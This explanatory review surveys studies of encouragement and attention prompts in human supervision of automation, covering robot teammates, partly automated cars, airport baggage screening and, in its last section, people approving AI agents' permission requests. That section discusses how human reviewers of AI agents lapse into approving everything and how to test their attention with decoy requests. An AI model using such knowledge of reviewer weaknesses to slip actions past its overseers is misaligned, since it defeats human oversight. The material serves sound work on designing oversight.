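The remarks seemed to encourage the outsiders to talk slightly more. In the minute after Jibo supported them by name, outsiders spoke about 0.7 seconds more than in the minute after it supported someone else. Insiders, the members of the original pair, spoke about 1.3 seconds less (p = 0.047 for the difference between outsiders and insiders). When the researchers compared only how much outsiders and insiders talked after receiving support, they found no significant difference.

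The robot's support may also have replaced some support from people. Without the robot's support, outsiders received about 28 seconds of short spoken acknowledgements, such as "okay", from their teammates. The reported averages imply about 20 seconds when the robot was supportive. Sebo and colleagues suggest that insiders felt less need to acknowledge the outsider when Jibo was already doing so. The evidence is weak, because the overall pattern had a p-value of 0.045 and the direct comparison between the two groups of outsiders was not significant.

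If the effect is real, an encouraging robot could have a drawback that experiments with one person would not detect. A supervisor who hears the robot praising an inspector all day might stop offering praise herself. Her praise could be more valuable than the robot's because she can judge the inspector's work and influence the inspector's career.

The researchers did not measure overreliance, but they recorded how often the robot answered questions. In the second round, it gave an average of 18 answers in the supportive groups and 20 in the others. The groups varied so much that this difference could easily be chance, and it gives no sign that support made the teenagers consult the robot more. However, they could ask about only a limited number of subjects, and looking up useful facts is different from accepting the robot's mistakes.

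Indiscriminate approval creates another problem when a person and a machine share a decision, because encouragement can also sound like agreement. If an inspector marks a harmless speck as a crack and the robot says "good catch", she may conclude that the robot has found a crack there too. She would then be more likely to make the same mistake on the next board. A robot that comments on her effort, for example by saying "you're being very thorough", would be less likely to mislead her.

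The US Army has tested a robot that commented on people's judgements in a task closer to inspection. In *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022), 32 people watched a simulated road while a robot searched a nearby building. They had to identify people and vehicles and notice any danger. The robot also tried to classify each person who entered the area, and asked the participant whether it was right. It was sometimes wrong, and the participant could then choose a better description from three options.

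The exchange with the "directive" robot ended there, but the "nondirective" robot then said whether it agreed with the participant's answer. The theory behind these labels describes a nondirective communicator as friendly, tactful and encouraging of others' ideas. But the robot in the experiment did not praise people or urge them on, so the result is more about feedback than encouragement.

The two groups checked the robot's classifications about equally well (p = 0.908), and their trust in it did not differ. Participants whose robot said less mostly did better at watching the road themselves.

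| Measure | Robot that commented on answers | Robot that did not | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People correctly identified | 58.8% | 73.0% | 0.122 |
| Dangerous people correctly identified | 82.4% | 89.5% | 0.229 |
| Time to identify a dangerous person, light traffic | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds | 0.832 |
| Time to identify a dangerous person, heavy traffic | 6.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds | 0.022 |

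The extra message may have taken people's attention from the road when they were busiest. An encouraging robot could do the same, because its remarks also take time to hear or read. But the researchers made dozens of comparisons, so a few p-values below 0.05 would probably appear by chance. Because the study was small, Wright and colleagues treated medium-sized differences as meaningful even when they were not statistically significant. This is risky, because small groups often differ by that much simply because of who happened to be in them.

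The score for checking the robot also combines approving its correct classifications with catching its mistakes, so equal scores don't rule out a difference in overreliance. Wright and colleagues could test for that difference more directly by separately analysing how participants responded to the robot's wrong classifications.

The way of speaking that makes people follow a robot may also differ between cultures. Wright and colleagues describe an experiment by Rau and colleagues in which Chinese participants trusted a robot more, and were more likely to accept its suggestions, when it made them implicitly rather than explicitly. German participants were less likely to follow the implicit robot. A gentle "perhaps we should look again" might therefore persuade some inspectors but seem evasive to others, so one experiment's result on friendly wording may not apply everywhere.

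Robots that use language models can hold longer conversations, which may build a closer relationship but interrupt more work. In *See You Later, Alligator* (Pineda, Brown and Huang, 2025), 58 people built a structure from plastic pipes with an industrial robot arm, asking it for the pipes they needed. The arm spoke only about the task with half of the participants, and also made small talk with the other half, using OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. With the small-talk group, it started a conversation after every other request and could respond whenever someone chatted to it.

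People reported significantly more rapport with the talkative robot. All 29 of them answered its small talk, and most kept talking to it after they had asked for the last pipe. When one participant asked the robot how many tasks it had completed that day, it replied that it wasn't sure, but that it felt they had "accomplished a lot together".

The people with the talkative robot took longer to finish but spent about as much time actively working, so the small talk seems to have added pauses without slowing the work itself. In pipe assembly, a pause only delays the job. But someone inspecting boards on a moving conveyor could miss a defect while thinking of a reply, so a robot for that job would do better to talk between batches.

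The arm handed people the pipes they requested and gave no judgements for them to check. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary industrial robot can build rapport through conversation, but it does not show whether rapport makes people accept the robot's mistakes. Pineda and colleagues also observed only a single session, in which the robot's conversation was new to everyone.

### No direct test

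No experiment appears to have varied a machine's encouragement during a long monitoring task and measured both people's attention and their reliance on the machine when it failed. Of the experiments described here, the US Army study comes closest. Participants had to keep watch and check a fallible robot, but the robot gave feedback on answers instead of encouragement.

*Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* describes an experiment in which a robot helped people take batteries apart. The researchers separately varied what the robot said and how well it worked. The reliable version loosened every screw and carried it to a bin. The unreliable version got stuck, failed to deliver screws, and eventually hit a battery and caused an explosion. This design can test whether the same words affect people differently depending on how well the robot works.

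But the robot's messages were assurances and warnings meant to adjust people's trust in it, not encouragement, and an exploding battery is much harder to overlook than an unmarked defect.

There is just as little evidence on whether people become dependent on encouragement itself. None of these experiments stopped a machine's encouragement and compared people's later performance with that of people who had never received it. The earlier experiment by Robison and colleagues withdrew scores halfway through, but the scores had not improved performance, so participants had no benefit to lose.

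## Attention prompts in cars, baggage screening and the review of AI agents

Many cars can steer within a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead, but their drivers still have to watch the road and take over when the system can't cope. Supervising the car is much like the inspector's job. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* notes that safety investigators have named overreliance as a contributing factor in crashes of partly automated cars. These cars usually monitor the driver's hands or eyes and display a message prompting her to refocus when she seems inattentive. Most of these messages are warnings rather than encouragement, because they point out a lapse and threaten consequences if she ignores them.

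### Seeing an obstacle and hitting it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues studied 106 Volvo employees on a test track. Each sat in a car that followed another car almost flawlessly for half an hour. The car in front then swerved and revealed an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either a full garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a car. In two of the three experiments, the participant's car did not brake or steer away.

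| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | Drivers who hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief instructions to supervise | None | None, because the car braked by itself |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits | To watch the road | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | Half-hour class with videos | To watch the road | 7 |
| 3 | 30 | The same class | To watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 |

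Without reminders, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for that long. Between 10 and 15 seconds before reaching the obstacle, drivers with reminders had their eyes on the road 93% of the time on average, compared with 76% for drivers without them. The reminders probably explain much of this difference, but the drivers who received them had also been given more thorough instructions.

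Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers with reminders (28%) hit the obstacle. In the second experiment, all five drivers who hit it were looking ahead throughout the last five seconds. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had expected the car to deal with it.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2020) examined the same 76 drivers more closely. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them about its limits. These drivers generally reacted later than the others, and some never touched the wheel. The balloon car surprised people sooner than the smaller garbage bag did, but they didn't start steering any sooner, so noticing the danger earlier was apparently not enough.

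Some of these drivers saw the obstacle but waited for the car to avoid it, whereas students in the circuit-board experiment may have looked at defects without seeing them. In terms of the earlier checking rule, the reminder got the drivers to look without changing p, their estimate of the chance that the machine would fail. An inspector could make the same mistake after a robot prompted her to look again, and telling her to concentrate would not help because she would already be concentrating. She might notice a dark line on a capacitor, decide that the robot would have marked it if it were a crack, and pass the board.

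Trust seems to explain which drivers waited. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. But all the drivers gave these ratings after the event, so the crash may have affected their answers. A rating from halfway through the drive would have been better evidence.

Looking at the road also mattered more than the paper's main conclusion suggests. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road earlier in the drive. Some of them may have had too little time to understand what was happening, regardless of what they expected the car to do.

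The experiments can't show whether the reminders prevented any crashes, because no group without reminders met the obstacle in a car that kept going. If half of such a group would have crashed, reminders and instructions together cut crashes by almost half. The effect of requiring drivers to hold the wheel is also uncertain. Nine of 30 drivers crashed with this rule and seven of 30 without it, a difference compatible with anything from a reduction of 16 percentage points in the crash rate to an increase of 29.

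The setting may have made drivers slower to intervene. They knew they were in an experiment, two researchers were in the car, and some drivers said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous.

In the second experiment, five of the 16 drivers hit the garbage bag even though the car had already failed 15 minutes earlier by drifting into the next lane. Six of the 16 did nothing when it drifted. If the driver did not steer, the car eventually returned to its lane by itself, so the incident may have taught those who waited that the car corrects its own mistakes.

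The wording of the reminders also differed between the experiments. The message in the second experiment, "Stay attentive! Look ahead", resembles a robot's prompt to refocus. The message in the third began with "Driver inattention", which sounds more like a reprimand. The crash rate with reminders about the road alone was 31% in the second experiment and 23% in the third, but the researchers had also changed the training, the sounds and the rules for triggering a message, so these rates can't be used to judge whether a kind message works better than a stern one.

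### A month with the same reminder

Half an hour is too short to show how people adapt to a prompt. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) recorded 14 people, all new to partly automated cars, who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The researchers were from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit US research organisation.

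Tesla's Autopilot system inferred attention from the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected too little force, it displayed a written instruction and a flashing light. If the driver still did not respond, it added sounds, then slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders.

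| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stopped at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |

Escalated reminders fell by 64%, so on that measure drivers became more attentive. But first-stage reminders rose by 26%. Although these were shorter on average, the total time drivers spent under them, calculated as their rate times their average length, rose from about 15 minutes per 1,000 miles in week 1 to 17 minutes in week 4.

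The increase in reminders understates how much drivers changed. A reminder could appear while the driver was holding the wheel, because a resting hand might not turn it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of about 80% of reminders in week 1, but only 43% in week 4. Combined with the rates in the table, these shares imply that reminders to drivers with both hands off the wheel rose from about 52 to about 189 per 1,000 miles. The estimate is rough because the video was often too poor to show the drivers' hands.

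Drivers also spent more time looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving around the first-stage reminders in week 4 than in week 1. They put their hands back on the wheel no faster, but took them off again about a second sooner after the reminder ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned how long they could do something else before the consequences became unpleasant.

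David Harkey, president of IIHS, explains in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that if a system trains people to think a small action counts as paying attention, they will perform that action. Drivers may also have come to rely on the reminder. A driver who knows that her car will alert her when she has been inattentive for too long has less reason to monitor her own attention. She then relies on the absence of a reminder instead of judging for herself whether she is attentive, much as a complacent inspector relies on the absence of marks on a board instead of searching it herself.

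The reminder also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. The share fell during the reminder because many drivers turned to the central display where it appeared. A spoken prompt might have avoided this, though it could have interfered with listening or thinking.

The study had no comparison group without reminders, so it can't show that the reminders caused drivers' growing inattention. Drivers might have taken their hands off the wheel even more often without reminders. The drivers were also getting used to a new car, and the researchers analysed behaviour only around the reminders. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The software dates from 2021 and 2022, when this system did not use its camera to monitor drivers, so a car that tracks the driver's eyes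 could have different effects.

A second study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), did include a change in the reminders. It followed 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks at some point between 2016 and 2019. Volvo updated the car's Pilot Assist system twice during the study. The first update mainly improved the automated steering. The second added a picture of hands on a wheel to the reminder, along with colours and sounds that became more urgent. Ten people drove the car before the updates, ten between them and nine after both.

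All three groups used phones, ate or did other distracting things more often with Pilot Assist than when driving unaided. In the first two groups, distraction increased in the second half of the month. The third group, which had the more urgent reminders, was distracted more than 30% of the time with Pilot Assist throughout the month.

The third group differed from the first two in several ways, so the results don't show that the stronger reminders backfired. The researchers had recruited its drivers based on how many highway miles they drove. Its training emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the first two groups' training emphasised the limits. The third group also had the improved steering, which may have made the car seem to need less supervision. Reagan told IIHS that the researchers couldn't attribute the differences between the groups to the software.

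Even the comparison between automated and unaided driving has a weakness, because drivers chose when to turn on Pilot Assist. A driver may turn it on because they want to eat a sandwich, in which case the decision to eat came before the automation.

Large ratios in this research can also describe rare behaviour. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, about an earlier study with the same system, reports that drivers who were used to Pilot Assist were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with it as without it. In the later study, drivers in each group had both hands off the wheel for less than 1% of all their highway driving time.

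Fleet Management Weekly's *IIHS many people treat partially automated vehicles as self driving* reports that the vast majority of surveyed owners who had received attention reminders found them helpful and felt safer using partial automation. That helps keep people from switching the reminders off, but it doesn't show that the owners supervised the car better. Drivers who feel safer may also decide they can watch the road less.

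### Rewards and alerts for bored supervisors

The closest thing to praise in this research is a game for manual driving. Chong and Baldwin describe an experiment by Bier and colleagues in which the game rewarded drivers for steering steadily and avoiding hazards. Drivers took longer to feel tired, kept to their lane better and had fewer accidents. The rewards depended on performance, so they gave drivers information about their driving as well as motivation.

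Rewarding a driver for supervising a partly automated car would be harder, because the car does most of the things the game rewarded. For most of the trip, its sensors can detect only whether she is looking ahead and holding the wheel. Praise would teach her to do those two things, but many drivers in the test-track experiments were doing both before they crashed.

People who supervise unmanned aircraft or other remote vehicles can face even longer periods with nothing to do. According to underload theories, a designer could help them by adding an occasional tone to break the monotony, even if the tone contains no encouragement or information about the vehicles.

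An experiment comparing such a tone with an encouraging message would have to measure how quickly operators notice that a vehicle is in trouble, not how quickly they acknowledge the prompt. Otherwise, they could seem to improve just by learning to press a button, much as Tesla drivers got better at preventing reminders from escalating.

### Fictitious threats in passengers' bags

Airport security has a more direct way to test whether people understand what they are looking at. In threat image projection, an X-ray system inserts a picture of a weapon or another threat into the image of a passenger's bag. Because the system inserted the threat, it can immediately show the screener whether she found it. This is performance feedback rather than encouragement.

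Screeners could benefit from this for two reasons. They see threats much more often, and they learn how well they did. The effect of frequency alone could be large even if they become no better at telling threats from harmless objects. Signal detection theory gives the best criterion for reporting a threat as

k = d′ ÷ 2 + ln[(1 − q) ÷ (q × r)] ÷ d′

Here q is the share of bags with a threat, and r is how many times worse it is to miss a threat than to stop a harmless bag. As threats become more common, the best criterion becomes lower. Suppose that d′ is 3 and r is 20:

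| Bags with a threat | Best criterion (k) | Threats found | Harmless bags stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.80 | 58% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 50 | 1.80 | 89% | 3.6% |

These numbers are invented, and real screeners may not adjust so precisely. But the example shows how the system could raise detection from 58% to 89% without any benefit from the feedback, while screeners stop about 14 times as many harmless bags. If detection rose by that much without more false alarms, the screeners would have become better at recognising threats, and feedback would be a likelier explanation. A screener who learns that she has just missed a dismantled gun knows more about what to look for in the next bag. She may also be more careful because she knows that the system records her results.

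To separate the two effects, researchers could give two groups the same number of fictitious threats but tell only one group its results. A third group could get immediate results on far fewer threats. All three would then need to screen the same realistic test bags, with threats they had not seen before. The detection rate for the fictitious threats would not be enough, because screeners can learn to recognise familiar pictures or the slightly unnatural way they fit into a bag. An airport also can't use that rate to compare its screeners before and after introducing the system, because it had no fictitious threats to score beforehand.

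If the screener also has an automated aid that marks suspicious objects, the aid must leave some of the fictitious threats unmarked. Otherwise she could get a perfect score by agreeing with every mark, and the feedback would reward her for relying on the aid.

A circuit-board robot could use the same method to give meaningful praise. "You found the crack we hid on that board" is encouraging, and the inspector knows it is true. She would also learn that she can find defects the robot has not marked. But if the factory hid many more cracks than normally occur, she might start rejecting more good boards.

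### Permission to act

AI agents carry out tasks for a person, such as writing and running software, and some ask for permission before they take certain actions. The request describes the proposed action and requires the person to make a decision, but it doesn't encourage her to think about it. Someone who gets dozens of reasonable requests in a row may begin to approve them without reading them.

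Developers can easily count how often people approve requests, but the approval rate is a poor measure of attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which would be harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests rejected, of 10 | Harmless requests rejected, of 990 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 8 | 20 | 97.2% |
| Rejects 28 requests at random | About 0.3 | About 27.7 | 97.2% |
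| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one catches most of the harmful requests and the other almost none. The third reviewer's rate is only slightly higher. Measuring how long people spend on each request has the same weakness as measuring where drivers look, because a person can read a command slowly, fail to understand what it would delete, and assume that the agent would not have suggested anything dangerous. A better test, as in baggage screening, would include some requests that only look harmful, which the system would never carry out even if approved.

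Checking everything can also be discouraging. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which people from psychology and computer science reviewed an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes, concentrating on borderline cases, or choosing tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

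The last of these strategies might keep a reviewer motivated but steer her away from mistakes, since the AI may well err most on the answers that are tedious to grade. The researchers did not report how many wrong grades each strategy caught, so the workshops show what people want from oversight but not what makes it effective.

The paper also describes a theory by Sterz and colleagues that helps explain the limits of encouragement. On this theory, an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own behaviour, and the intention to do the job properly. Encouragement mainly affects the intention, and a prompt to refocus may help with self-control. Neither gives a reviewer knowledge of what a command will do, just as a reminder to watch the road did not make drivers understand that their car would hit the obstacle.

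Asking people to review fewer requests might help more than encouraging them to read every one. Suppose the agent's developer can identify the 100 riskiest requests out of 1,000, and these include 9 of the 10 harmful ones. A reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful requests she sees would then stop about 7. If she had to review all 1,000 and caught only 30% because her attention lapsed, she would stop 3. The shorter list also makes harmful requests more common, at about 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 100, so she has more reason to expect one. However, nobody reviews the tenth harmful request, and if the developer's sorting is worse than this, the shorter list could let through more harm than it prevents.
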